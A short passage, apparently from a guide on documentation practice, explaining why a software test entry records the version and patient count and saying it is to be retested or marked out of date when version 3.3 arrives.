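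The developer could also put a new date on the entry without repeating the test, so the entry gives the software version and the number of patients as well. When version 3.3 arrives, the developer should repeat the test or mark the entry as out of date.
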